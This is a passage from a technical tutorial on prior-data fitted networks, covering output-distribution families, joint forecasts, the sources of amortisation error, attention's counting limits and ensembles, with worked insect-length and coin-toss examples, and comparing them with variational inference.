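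More context data doesn't reduce the error of a normal output when the noise itself has two peaks. If the males and females of a species differ greatly in length and the data don't record sex, the correct forecast for the next insect's length has two peaks however many specimens the biologist has measured, so the error stays the same.

### An exponential prior on the mean

The exponential prior on mean length, which rules out negative means, leads to an exact formula when combined with the likelihood Binz and colleagues use. The derivation takes only a few steps, although they present this prior as a case without an exact formula.

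Let the prior density be proportional to e^(−λμ) for μ > 0, and let n specimens have an average length of x̄. Observations within a species have variance σ² = 4. As a function of μ, the product of prior and likelihood is proportional to

exp( −λμ − n(μ − x̄)² / (2σ²) ), for μ > 0

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so completing the square gives a normal curve with mean x̄ − λσ²/n and variance σ²/n, cut off at zero. Its normalizing constant is a value of the cumulative normal distribution, which any statistics package can compute. The predictive distribution has a similar formula.

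With a prior mean of 10 cm (λ = 0.1), the normal curve for the specimens of 16, 12 and 15 cm has a mean of 14.20 cm and a standard deviation of 1.15 cm. Zero is more than 12 standard deviations below the mean, so the cut-off removes almost nothing and the posterior is practically normal. It is also practically normal for any three specimens between 12 and 16 cm.

Near zero, the posterior is asymmetric because part of the normal curve is cut off. If three specimens average 1 cm, the cut-off removes 23% of the curve. This asymmetry is measured by *skewness*, which is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one.

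| Specimens | Skewness of the posterior | Skewness of the forecast | Cost of a normal output (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 12 and 15 cm | 0.00 | 0.00 | practically 0 |
| Three, averaging 1 cm | 0.70 | 0.04 | less than 0.001 |
| None | 2.00 | 1.89 | 0.27 |

In the middle row, the posterior is clearly skewed, but the forecast for the next specimen is almost normal because ordinary variation between specimens has a standard deviation of 2 cm, while the uncertainty about the mean is only 0.86 cm. The network outputs the forecast, so the skew in the posterior causes almost no error. The normal form causes a large error only before the first specimen, when the forecast follows the long right tail of the prior.

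(The exponential prior also fails to keep the specimens' lengths positive. Under the normal likelihood, a species with a mean of 1 cm would have a negative length in 31% of specimens.)

The example therefore supports neither half of the argument well, because the posterior has a formula and the error from a normal output is negligible for these data. The two-peaked forecast is better evidence for the claim about form, even though its integrals are trivial.

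### More flexible outputs

A designer who expects several peaks can have the network output the weight, mean and standard deviation of each normal distribution in a *mixture*. Two components reproduce the two-peaked forecast exactly. The network can instead output the settings of a *normalising flow*, an invertible function g that maps the outcome y to a standard normal variable. The density is then the standard normal density at g(y) multiplied by |g′(y)|. The number of components still limits which distributions a mixture can represent, and the flexibility of g does the same for a flow.

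Müller and colleagues chose a histogram for their prior-data fitted networks. They divide the range of outcomes into bins, and the network assigns a probability to each bin with a softmax, as in classification. The density within a bin is its probability divided by its width. They draw a large sample of outcomes from the training prior and use it to choose bins that are equally likely under that prior. For priors with unbounded outcomes, they replace the outermost bin on each side with a half-normal distribution, scaled so that half of its probability falls within the original bin.

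They also prove that a histogram over a finite range can approximate any distribution with full support and a finite density that is continuous almost everywhere, to within any chosen KL divergence. The theorem bounds KL(histogram || truth), but training minimises KL(truth || histogram). When the truth has full support, the divergence that training minimises is infinite for every such histogram, because the histogram gives zero density to everything outside its range. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a histogram suits the training loss, and the half-normal tails are essential for unbounded outcomes.

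#### Why histograms train well

Müller and colleagues compared a histogram output with a normal output on a Gaussian process with fixed settings, trying the same four learning rates for each, and the histogram did much better. The exact predictive distribution in this problem is itself normal, so the normal output could have matched it, and its larger error must have come from training. Müller and colleagues had chosen the histogram partly because neural networks are known to work well on classification. Their result suggests that ease of training, as well as flexibility, can be a reason to choose an output family.

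#### The cost of bin width

*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows that if training ignores outcomes outside the histogram's range, a histogram network's best output gives each bin its true probability, rescaled so that the bins sum to one. The output matches these rescaled probabilities much as moment matching matches the mean and variance, and it loses all detail within each bin.

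For a smooth forecast, the loss from using bins is small. If the true distribution is normal with standard deviation s and the bin width w is well below s, the loss is about w²/(24s²) nats. For the insects, with s = 2.27 cm and bins of 1 cm, that is 0.008 nats. Halving the bin width divides the loss by about four.

Kang and colleagues measure the error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They prove an upper bound on this error. One term of the bound is proportional to 1/C, where C is the number of equal-width bins, another accounts for the probability outside the range the bins cover, and the others depend on the network, including its depth. When they trained transformers on linear and Gaussian-process regression with 16 to 256 bins, the error fell steadily as the bins narrowed.

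Narrow forecasts are harder to represent with bins. When a task has little noise and the context is long, nearly all of the true probability may lie inside one bin, and the network can't represent where in the bin it lies. If the true distribution's standard deviation is a tenth of the bin's width, the loss is about 0.9 nats, which is larger than the loss from the best normal distribution in the two-peaked example.

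With equally likely bins, coarse resolution is a problem mainly for unusual outcomes. Across all insect species, lengths in cm follow N(10, 3.61²). If this distribution is divided into 100 equally likely bins, those near 10 cm are 0.09 cm wide, but the second from either end is 0.98 cm wide. The bins are narrowest where the training prior puts most outcomes, which works well on average over the prior but gives the coarsest forecasts for tasks least like the typical training task.

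#### The cost of the tails

Beyond the last boundary, the designer fixes the shape of the tail, and the network sets only how much probability the tail receives. The logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance, so a half-normal tail has a finite expected log loss only if the true predictive distribution has a finite variance. For a quantity with occasional extreme values, such as an insurance claim or a river's flood level, a few outcomes can produce very large log losses.

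*TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a model for tabular data, uses exponential tails, whose log loss grows only in proportion to the distance. The network predicts *quantiles*, the values below which the outcome falls with given probabilities, such as 10% or 90%. Quantiles lie close together where the forecast is concentrated, so their resolution adapts to each forecast instead of depending on a histogram's fixed boundaries. However, the network may predict a 60% quantile below its 50% quantile, which is impossible in a valid distribution, and a list of quantiles doesn't by itself give a density. TabICLv2 therefore corrects the order of the quantiles, constructs a distribution from them, and then attaches the exponential tails.

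Histograms remain competitive. Prior Labs kept a histogram output in TabPFN-3 and computes quantiles by inverting its cumulative distribution. TabPFN-3 ranked ahead of TabICLv2 and three methods fitted separately to each dataset on quantile forecasts, scored by *pinball loss*. This loss penalises errors above and below a predicted quantile differently, so that the true quantile has the lowest expected loss. A histogram can therefore yield good quantiles, but the ranking doesn't show which form of output is better, because TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 also differ in architecture and training data.

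The density scores in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) also partly reflect how the paper converts model outputs to densities. It joins the densities at the centres of the histogram's bins with straight lines, evaluates the result at 200 points and rescales it. For TabICL's quantiles, it interpolates the cumulative distribution and differentiates it numerically. These conversions smooth over the features that distinguish one output form from another.

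### Predicting several outcomes together

All of these outputs describe one unknown quantity at a time. In the transformer of Müller and colleagues, the prediction for each query point depends on the context but not on the other query points. A user who requests forecasts for the next 30 insects in one pass receives 30 separate distributions, with no information about how the lengths vary together.

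The lengths of the 30 new insects vary together because all the insects belong to the same species. If the species mean is higher than the three specimens suggest, all the new insects will tend to be longer than expected. The correlation between any two new lengths is the share of the forecast's variance that comes from uncertainty about the species mean, 1.16/5.16, or 0.22.

Treating the forecasts as independent makes a forecast for two insects only 0.03 nats worse, but it makes a forecast of the average length of 30 insects far too confident. The standard deviation of that average should be 1.14 cm. Assuming independence gives 0.41 cm, even though each of the 30 forecasts is exactly right, because the shared uncertainty then appears to average out.

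*Practical Conditional Neural Processes Via Tractable Dependent Predictions* (Markou, Vaughan and Requeima, 2022) gives heat waves and floods as practical cases where dependence between predictions matters. A heat wave is several hot days in a row, so its probability depends on how temperatures on neighbouring days are correlated, which separate forecasts for each day can't capture.

The log loss used in training scores each held-out point separately, so it doesn't penalise a network for failing to model correlations between points. A network can therefore have zero amortisation error without modelling these correlations.

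#### Networks that output correlations

One solution is to have the network output a covariance matrix for all the queries, as in Bruinsma and colleagues' Gaussian neural process. They tested it on functions drawn from known Gaussian processes. The scores below are log likelihoods on the smoothest of these functions, so higher is better.

| Forecaster | Log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Exact forecast | 0.70 |
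| Network with correlations | 0.70 |
| Exact forecast without correlations | −0.81 |
| Network without correlations | −0.80 |

Each network matched the best possible score for its output family, within measurement uncertainty. Almost all of the 1.5 shortfall for the network without correlations therefore came from the form of its predictive distribution, rather than from imperfect learning.

A joint normal distribution still can't express non-normal forecasts. On sawtooth functions, which jump abruptly, the same network scored 0.42, against 1.20 for a network that can express them. The normal form doesn't explain the whole gap, because a network with normal outputs and no correlations scored 0.55. A family that allows correlations also includes forecasts without them, so the correlated network had evidently not reached its optimum. Training it also took about six times as long per pass through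 the data as training the others on the most demanding problems.

#### Feeding predictions back

The other solution needs no change to the network. By the chain rule of probability, the joint forecast for two outcomes is

p(y₁, y₂ | D) = p(y₁ | D) × p(y₂ | D, y₁)

Both factors are forecasts of a single outcome, which the network already provides. The user draws a value for the first outcome from its forecast, adds it to the context as if someone had observed it, and asks for the second. Suppose the first draw for the insects is 18 cm. The forecast for the next insect then moves from 13.77 to 14.73 cm, and its standard deviation falls from 2.27 to 2.21 cm. A low first draw moves it the other way. Over many repetitions, the pairs have the correct correlation of 0.22. (Long runs of such draws also carry information about the network's implied posterior over tasks.)

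*Autoregressive Conditional Neural Processes* (Bruinsma, Markou and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to networks that had learned only separate normal forecasts. The resulting joint forecasts were not normal and had strong dependence between the predicted values. They were much better than the separate forecasts on a wide range of simulated and real data, and competitive with forecasts from more complicated networks that need more computation to run and are harder to train.

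Sampling predictions one after another takes more computation at prediction time, because each draw requires another pass through a longer context. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) reports that the computation for K joint predictions from N observations scales as K(N + K)². Its method reduces this to N² + NK + K² by processing the original context once and keeping the new draws in a separate buffer. In the paper's tests, joint sampling was up to 20 times faster without a loss of accuracy.

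#### Joint forecasts that depend on the order

If every single-outcome forecast is exact, the chain rule gives the exact joint forecast, whatever the order of the outcomes. If the forecasts are approximate, the joint forecast can depend on that order, as the problem with two possible means shows.

With no context, the best network with a normal output draws the first outcome from N(0, 10). With that draw in its context, it usually forecasts a distribution close to N(3, 1) or N(−3, 1) for the second. The first outcome then falls between −1 and 1 about 25% of the time and the second about 5% of the time, although the correct figure for both is 2.3%. Adding the first draw to the context removes most of the error in the second forecast, but the two outcomes have different distributions when they should be interchangeable.

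*Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) concludes that forecasts made this way no longer define a stochastic process, that is, a single consistent set of joint distributions for all possible queries. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) likewise notes that predicting a group of points together and predicting them one by one can give different answers.

Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, tested current tabular models, including TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, for such contradictions by chaining predictions for two columns of the same row. On a wine dataset, for example, they first used the model to predict a wine's quality rating without giving its colour. They then predicted the rating assuming red and assuming white, and averaged the two forecasts using the model's own probabilities for the colours. The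 average should match the first forecast if both come from one joint distribution, but for some wines they differed greatly. Every model failed this test on every dataset, and every model's joint forecast also depended on which column was predicted first.

Klötergens and colleagues prove that the size of a contradiction sets a minimum for the model's distance from the process that generated the data, but this minimum doesn't apply to its distance from the Bayesian forecast. When they leave colour out of a query, they also remove the colour column from the context, because the models require both to have the same columns. The two routes therefore use different data, and even an exact Bayesian forecaster could give different answers. Distinguishing contradictions caused by the network from those caused by the changed context would require a prior whose exact forecasts are known.

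## Errors from the network and its training

A histogram with enough narrow bins can describe almost any forecast, but the network still has to compute the right probability for each bin. Its amortisation error, the expected KL divergence from the exact Bayesian forecast to its own, therefore also depends on which functions the network can compute and which weights training finds.

### Three sources of error

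Write R(q) for the average log loss of a forecaster q under the training prior, q̂ for the trained network and π for the exact Bayesian forecaster. The amortisation error is R(q̂) − R(π). Hülskamp and colleagues split it by placing two hypothetical networks between q̂ and π. The network q* has the weights with the lowest average loss over all datasets the prior can produce, and q_M has the weights with the lowest loss on the M datasets used in training. Then

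optimisation error = R(q̂) − R(q_M)

estimation error = R(q_M) − R(q*)

approximation error = R(q*) − R(π)

and the three add up to the amortisation error. Approximation error is what remains with the best possible weights, including any loss from the form of the output. Estimation error arises because M datasets represent the prior imperfectly. Optimisation error arises because gradient descent may stop at weights other than those of q_M. It can be negative, since q_M is best only on the training datasets and a network that stopped earlier may do better on new ones.

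Nobody can find q_M or q* for a network of realistic size. Researchers therefore study approximation error mainly through proofs about what a network can compute, and the other two errors through experiments that vary the training.

### Why some transformers cannot count

Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained prior-data fitted networks on coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, with contexts of 1 to 100 tosses. When they gave the best of these networks contexts that contained only heads, its forecast for the next toss was the same however many heads there were. The exact probability of another head rises from 0.66 after one head to 0.91 after ten and 0.98 after 100.

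The cause is the way attention combines observations. An attention layer gives each observation i a weight w_i and a value v_i, and outputs the weighted average

Σ w_i v_i / Σ w_i

If the context consists of n identical observations, they all have the same w and v, so n cancels and the output is nwv / nw = v. The original PFN architecture has no position information to distinguish these observations, so every later layer also receives the same input whatever n is. The network must therefore give the same forecast for all contexts that contain only heads. If context sizes are spread evenly from 1 to 100, the best such forecast is 0.87, and its error is 0.14 nats after one head and 0.09 nats after 100. Training cannot reduce this error, so it is approximation error.

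The same argument applies whenever two datasets have the same proportions but different sizes. Suppose the biologist's three insect lengths, 16, 12 and 15 cm, each occur twice, giving six specimens. The exact forecast moves from N(13.77, 2.27²) to N(14.03, 2.15²), because the extra data reduce the prior's influence, but the network's forecast can't change. Precise measurements rarely repeat exactly, so a network may be able to infer a dataset's size indirectly, but repeats are common in categorical data.

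A small change to the architecture removes the obstacle. In their 2025 paper, Müller and colleagues suggest zero attention, which adds one entry with the value zero to every average. Suppose heads have the value ½ and tails −½, and each toss has half the weight of the added entry. With h heads in n tosses, the average plus ½ is then

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

which is the exact forecast under a uniform prior on the coin's bias. The added entry acts like two imaginary tosses, one head and one tail. Another remedy is to add the observations' values instead of averaging them. Shreshtth and colleagues note that theorists often prefer sums for this reason, since a sum preserves the number of observations. The second version of TabPFN instead adds random noise features to the data, so that identical rows become different.

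Even when a network has access to the count, its later layers must extract it. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analyse a transformer that attends only to copies of one symbol. The attention output is inversely proportional to the number of copies, and they prove that a feedforward layer needs a width proportional to the context length to recover the exact number. Counts also interfere with one another when there are more distinct symbols than dimensions in the network's representation of each symbol. In small transformers they trained from scratch, accuracy fell at this threshold.

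When the context is long, a network can forecast well without counting exactly. Under the uniform prior, the probability of another head is 0.9902 after 100 straight heads and 0.9903 after 101, so confusing the two counts barely changes the forecast. The number of observations matters most in short contexts, where the prior still has a strong influence.

### Attention as an iterative solver

Approximation error also has an upper limit wherever someone can write down weights that produce nearly the right forecast. Kang and colleagues do this for Gaussian-process regression with known settings. The exact forecast at a new input x is normal, with

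mean = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹Y

variance = κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k

The kernel κ gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The matrix G contains the kernel values for all pairs of context inputs, k contains the values for each context input paired with x, Y contains the observed outcomes, and σ² is the noise variance.

Both formulas require a matrix inverse, which a transformer has no direct way to compute. Richardson iteration, a form of gradient descent, reaches the same answer using only weighted sums. It starts with an estimate u of zero at every input and repeatedly applies

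new u(x) = u(x) + η [ Σ κ(x_i, x)(v_i − u(x_i)) − σ²u(x) ]

where η is the step size. With the outcomes Y as the targets v, the estimate at the new input converges to the mean of the forecast. With k as the targets, it converges to the amount that the context subtracts from the variance.

The sum in this update has the form of an attention layer, with the kernel as the weights and the differences between the targets and the current estimates as the values. A direct connection from each layer to the next supplies the remaining term, −σ²u(x). One layer can therefore carry out one step for the mean and the variance together.

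The insect problem is a simple case. Measure lengths as deviations from the prior mean of 10 cm, so that the three specimens are at 6, 2 and 5. The unknown function is a constant, the species mean, so κ is 9 for every pair of specimens, and σ² is 4. The update becomes

new u = u + η(117 − 31u)

With η = 0.02, the forecast means after one to four layers are 12.34, 13.23, 13.57 and 13.70 cm. Each layer removes 62% of the remaining distance to the exact answer of 13.77 cm.

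The final part of the network converts the mean and variance into probabilities for the bins of a histogram. The logarithm of a normal density is a quadratic in y, so a feedforward layer only has to compute the coefficients of y and y², evaluate the quadratic at the centre of each bin and apply a softmax. For the complete network, Kang and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the exact forecast is at most a constant multiple of

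e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε

where L is the number of attention layers, C the number of bins, δ the error of the feedforward layer and ε the probability outside the histogram's range. The number ρ, which is below 1, limits the fraction of the error that survives each layer. With enough bins and a wide enough feedforward layer, depth is the main constraint.

In experiments with 2 to 32 layers, the error fell roughly as a power of the depth, which is slower than the exponential term in the bound. This may be because ρ varies between datasets, so a few datasets on which the error falls slowly dominate the average.

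#### Larger contexts

Training fixes the step size, but the right step size depends on the amount of data. With 30 specimens instead of three, the factor 31 in the insect update becomes 274. A step of 0.02 then overshoots, and each layer multiplies the error by 4.5. A step below 0.007 would avoid this with 30 specimens but converge slowly with three.

Dividing each update by the total kernel weight s solves this problem. The total weight is 27 for three specimens and 270 for 30. With a step size of 0.8, each layer now leaves 8% of the error for three specimens and 19% for 30. Kang and colleagues trained networks with and without this normalisation on contexts of 64 to 128 observations and tested them on 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply without normalisation but remained stable with it.

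Ordinary attention also normalises its weights, but outputs only the average and discards s. The construction needs s again to scale the term that pulls the estimate towards the prior mean, and the modified layers can access s directly. The proof therefore doesn't show that an ordinary transformer without position information can solve the problem. When observations are repeated, such a transformer can't solve it, because n cancels.

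Large contexts remain harder than small ones even with normalisation. For a common smooth kernel, Kang and colleagues prove that a depth proportional to the number of observations is enough if every layer uses the same step size. In their experiments, deeper networks and a wider range of training sizes improved predictions for large contexts, but at any fixed depth the error grew with context size.

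The paper states that its proofs concern what a transformer can compute, not what training finds. Its trained networks kept much of the construction's structure, including which weights were zero. The experiments therefore show that gradient descent can find good weights within that structure, but not that a standard transformer trained in the usual way learns this algorithm.

### How many training datasets a network needs

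In the two-coin problem, estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training datasets. Suppose a forecaster keeps a table with one probability of heads on the second toss for each possible first toss, and estimates it from M simulated sequences. About M/2 of these begin with heads. The fraction of those that also have heads on the second toss will differ slightly from the true value of 0.68 by chance, which produces an average KL divergence of about 1/M. The same holds for sequences that begin with tails. The estimation error is therefore about 0.001 nats with 1,000 sequences and 0.0001 nats with 10,000.

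A table with k separate probabilities has an estimation error of about k/(2M) when M is large. After 20 tosses, a table with an entry for every possible context needs about a million probabilities. A table that uses only the number of heads minus the number of tails needs 21, and about 10,000 sequences are enough to bring its error down to 0.001 nats. Neither table has any approximation error, so the smaller table's advantage comes entirely from ignoring distinctions that don't affect the prediction.

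A designer usually doesn't know which distinctions matter and has to accept a trade-off. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* makes it explicit for a simplified transformer that averages m learned features of the observations. With N training datasets of p observations each, the expected squared difference from the Bayesian prediction is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

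where d is the number of inputs plus one and α describes the smoothness of the function to be learned. More features reduce the approximation term m^(−2α/d) but increase the estimation term m/(pN). Longer datasets help because each one provides more predictions to learn from, but they leave the term 1/N unchanged. However often a program tosses one coin, it learns nothing about the other coins in the prior.

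The theorem assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training datasets, so its bound does not include optimisation error. Only experiments can show how large this error is in real networks.

### Measuring the total error

The priors behind current tabular models contain hidden variables and discontinuous steps for which nobody can compute the likelihood, so MCMC can't serve as a reference for them. According to Hülskamp and colleagues, earlier comparisons with MCMC also used small contexts and low-dimensional problems, and MCMC, though used as the reference, did worse than the network.

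The researchers therefore built a prior for which MCMC is feasible. In this prior, a random neural network with two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units takes four features and outputs the probability that the label is 1. All its weights come from a standard normal distribution. The features either follow a normal distribution or come from TabICLv2's training data generator, which produces realistic tables with correlated and categorical columns. They trained versions of TabICLv2 from scratch on 3.2 million datasets from this prior and tested them on 512 new tasks for each hidden width, with contexts of 4 to 4,096 observations.

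For each task, the reference pooled 24 MCMC chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Adding chains beyond about 12 made little difference, but the reference still has some error. Subtracting the reference's log loss from the network's gives the network's amortisation error minus the reference's error, so this comparison understates the network's error.

The network nearly matched the reference at all context sizes but remained slightly worse. The context sizes at which the difference was visible depended on the sizes of the training tables. The researchers drew the number of rows either uniformly between 16 and 4,608 or log-uniformly, which produces more small tables, and used a random 10% to 90% of the rows as context. This gives approximately the following shares of small and large contexts.

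| Distribution of table sizes | Contexts under 64 observations | Contexts over 2,048 observations | Where the network's log loss visibly exceeded the reference's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.5% | 18% | Small contexts |
| Log-uniform | 39% | 4% | Large contexts |

In both cases, the network did worst on the table sizes that were rare in training. The correct forecast for a given context is the same under both distributions, because table size is independent of the task. A designer can therefore choose the table sizes on which the network will be most accurate without changing what it is supposed to learn.

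Relative to the variation between MCMC chains, however, the network's error grew with context size under both distributions of table size. With uniform sizes, the KL divergence from the pooled reference to the network was 1.7 times the divergence to a single chain at 64 observations and 5.5 times at 4,096. With log-uniform sizes, the ratios were 3.0 and 11. A large context leaves little uncertainty about the task, so the chains probably agree more closely, and even a small network error is large by comparison. At 4,096 observations, the network's forecasts were also not extreme enough when the correct forecast was close to 0 or 1.

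The error was concentrated in a small share of inputs. With 1,024 observations or more, the worst 10% of inputs accounted for over 80% of the total error, while the worst 10% of tasks accounted for at most a third. The worst inputs lay near the boundary between the two classes. The MCMC chains also differed most from one another there, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the network and MCMC at any one input is the network's error.

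Checking calibration did not reveal these errors, because the network and the reference were both almost perfectly calibrated on average. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Someone who predicts 0.5 for every toss in the two-coin problem is also calibrated, since half of all tosses are heads. But they lose 0.07 nats on the second toss by ignoring the first.

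The regression results are harder to interpret. TabICLv2 predicts 999 quantiles, and small errors in neighbouring quantiles produce large errors in the density between them, which increase the log loss. The network nearly matched the reference on the continuous ranked probability score, which compares cumulative distributions and needs no density. The remaining gap at intermediate context sizes came almost entirely from tasks with little noise, where the exact forecast narrows quickly and the network's narrowed more slowly. On the same tasks with the largest contexts, the network did better than the reference because the pooled chains gave forecasts that were too wide, so a shrinking gap can mean that the reference is getting worse.

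### What more data and larger networks change

For priors without a reference, Hülskamp and colleagues compared networks with each other. They trained groups of four small networks that differed only in their random seeds and training data, and varied M, the number of distinct training datasets. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so networks with fewer datasets trained on each one more often. To approximate the estimation error, they subtracted the loss of a similar network trained on a million or more datasets.

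This estimate fell in proportion to M^(−a), with a between 0.86 and 1.14 across architectures and sizes. That is close to the 1/M rate of the table of coin probabilities. Over the range tested, the estimation error fell by a factor of 30 to 50.

The researchers measured how often two networks disagreed on the most likely class in real datasets from the TabArena benchmark. The rate dropped quickly at first, then more slowly after about 10,000 training datasets. From that point to the largest amount of training data, it fell from 9.1% to 7.6% for TabICLv2. For nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN, it fell by almost half, from 6.7% to 3.7%, so the levelling off was clearer for TabICLv2. Tests on synthetic data from the training prior showed the same pattern.

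Larger networks disagreed less, but the improvement was gradual. Increasing TabICLv2 from 1.5 to 9 million weights reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9% on TabArena and from 9.4% to 8.2% on synthetic data.

If the disagreement came from too little training data, it should have fallen along with the estimation error. It persisted, which suggests that separate training runs learn different functions and that training on more datasets doesn't make those functions agree. This is consistent with optimisation error, possibly combined with approximation error, but the experiment can't separate the two.

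### Shared and removable error

Disagreement between networks reveals only part of their error. Let q₁ to q_K be the forecasts of K networks, q̄ their average and p the exact forecast. Then

average of KL(p || q_k) = KL(p || q̄) + Δ

where Δ is the expected value, under p, of log q̄ minus the average of log q_k. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the networks agree. Averaging the forecasts eliminates Δ, so Hülskamp and colleagues call it the *removable* error. The other term, KL(p || q̄), is the *shared* error, which remains after averaging.

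In the two-coin problem, the exact probability of heads after one head is 0.68. The table shows the errors, in nats, of three pairs of networks.

| Forecasts of the two networks | Average error | Shared | Removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 and 0.78 | 0.0239 | 0 | 0.0239 |
| 0.73 and 0.83 | 0.0365 | 0.0266 | 0.0099 |
| 0.78 and 0.78 | 0.0266 | 0.0266 | 0 |

The pair that agrees perfectly has a larger average error than the pair that disagrees most. Both of its forecasts are 0.78 when the answer should be 0.68, and the error can't be detected by comparing them. The networks that can't count are an extreme case, because if several of them reached their optimum, they would all predict 0.87 after one head, with an error of 0.14 nats.

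Researchers can estimate the removable error without knowing the exact forecast. They simulate datasets from the training prior and compare the log loss of the averaged forecast with the average log loss of the individual networks. Measuring the shared error requires the exact forecast or a good substitute.

The networks' average amortisation error must be at least as large as its removable part. On synthetic data, the average KL divergence from each small network's forecast to the group's average was 0.016 nats with 1.5 million weights and 0.014 with 9 million. These figures are approximately the removable error if the averaged forecast is close to the exact one. Larger networks may mostly reduce the shared part of the error, as Hülskamp and colleagues suggest, but their experiment can't measure that part.

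### Averaging several networks

Averaging the forecasts of several separately trained networks, a method known as a *deep ensemble*, corrects the removable error. Hülskamp and colleagues tested ensembles of eight TabICLv2 networks, or four at the largest of the small sizes, on 30 TabArena classification datasets. With contexts of 1,000 observations, which is within the training range, the ensembles' average log predictive density was 1.7% to 3.1% better than a single network's. For a network with a log loss of 0.40 nats, this is an improvement of 0.007 to 0.012 nats. An ensemble was about as accurate as one network of the next larger size.

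These gains don't directly measure removable amortisation error, because the test used real data. Networks may also disagree on real tables because the training prior doesn't generate similar ones, and averaging helps in those cases too.

The researchers also averaged predictions over many sets of weights close to those of one trained network. A variational method for choosing these weights improved predictions by 0.2% to 2.5% within the training range, with the smallest gains for the largest networks. Sampling weights near each member of an ensemble added at most 0.42% to the ensemble's gain. Most of the useful variation is therefore between separate training runs, as expected if each run reaches a different solution.

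Ensembling also helped eight full-size networks with 27.5 million weights each, though by less. On 170 classification datasets from another benchmark, TALENT, the ensemble's log predictive density was about 0.8% better than that of its average member after each of three training stages. On the largest datasets, the members improved by 6.0% between the first stage and the last. Further training made every network better without making the networks agree, so most of the improvement must have come from reducing errors they shared.

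Each full-size network in the ensemble received 27.5% of the training steps of the official TabICLv2 model. On TabArena, the ensemble had an Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons, of 1552, while its individual members scored between 1460 and 1514. The official model scored 1575, and its difference from the ensemble is within the margin of error. Training the members in parallel would take about 37% of the time needed for the official model, but about three times as much total computation, and each prediction takes eight times as much computation. Four members provide about 85% of the full ensemble's gain with half its computation per prediction.

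### Why rare cases stay poorly learned

The training loss is an average over the prior, so a dataset's influence on the network's weights depends on how often similar datasets occur. If a table stores a separate probability for each context, a context that occurs in a fraction f of M training datasets has about fM examples and an expected error of 1/(2fM). With a million datasets, the error is about 0.0005 nats for a context that occurs once in 1,000 datasets and 0.05 nats for one that occurs once in 100,000. Weighted by frequency, the two errors add the same amount to the average loss, although the rarer context's error is 100 times larger.

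A neural network can do better than a table by applying what it learns from common cases to rare ones. But its capacity and number of training steps are limited, and gradient descent uses most of both on common cases. Most priors favour simple functions, so networks train mostly on easy datasets, as Müller and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper.

Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the errors that remain after training to inputs that are rare under the prior. The results for different table sizes support this directly, because the visible gap moved to whichever context sizes were less common. The evidence is weaker for individual inputs. A small share of test points accounts for most of the gain from averaging, but the researchers call it only plausible that these points are rare. In the test against MCMC, the largest errors were near class boundaries, where a prediction may be hard to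 compute even if similar inputs are common.

Müller and colleagues (2025) propose *importance sampling* as a remedy. The program would generate difficult datasets more often than they occur under the prior, and multiply the loss on each dataset by its probability under the prior divided by its probability under the new distribution. The expected loss, and hence the optimal forecast, would stay the same, but the network would train on more examples of rare cases. The difficulty is identifying which datasets to generate more often. They suggest using a second model to predict where the gradients are large, or tracking which parts of the prior have shown the most improvement in recent training, but they don't test either method.

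## Comparison with variational inference

Variational inference makes different errors from a network trained to predict, because it normally approximates the posterior over a task's parameters instead of the predictive distribution, and because it minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(approximation || truth).

### The evidence lower bound

Let D be the data from one task, t the task's unknown parameters and r(t) the distribution that approximates the posterior p(t | D). We cannot compute the divergence between r(t) and the posterior directly, because the posterior's formula contains p(D), the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

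Chen (2025), in *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models*, gives the usual derivation. Multiply and divide by r(t) inside the integral for p(D):

log p(D) = log ∫ r(t) [p(D, t) / r(t)] dt ≥ ∫ r(t) log [p(D, t) / r(t)] dt

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). Computing it requires only p(D, t), the prior times the likelihood, and an average over r, which is easy to sample from.

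Substituting p(D, t) = p(D) p(t | D) shows how far the bound falls short:

ELBO(r) = log p(D) − KL( r(t) || p(t | D) )

For a fixed model, log p(D) doesn't depend on r. Maximising the ELBO therefore minimises the reverse KL from the approximation to the posterior.

For the insects of 16, 12 and 15 cm, log p(D) is −7.85. The ELBO is −16.34 when r is the prior, N(10, 3²). It rises as r approaches the posterior, N(13.77, 1.08²), and equals log p(D) when r is the posterior.

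Some variational methods, such as the variational autoencoder, learn a model of the data and an approximate posterior together. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) point out in *Amortized Inference Regularization* that training can then raise the ELBO by changing the model so that its posteriors are easier to approximate.

### Four separate choices

The outer-loop loss is a constant plus the average forward KL divergence from the exact forecast to the network's. Variational inference instead maximises the ELBO, which minimises the reverse KL divergence and approximates the distribution over parameters rather than the forecast. The network is also trained once for all datasets, using samples, while variational inference needs a separate optimisation for each dataset and formulas for the densities.

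These choices are partly independent. *Neural posterior estimation* uses a loss that differs from the outer-loop loss only in its target. A program draws parameters t, then data D, and a network learns to assign high density to t given D. The loss is the average of −log r(t | D), where r is the network's density. By the same algebra as for forecasts, this equals a constant plus the average forward KL from the posterior to r.

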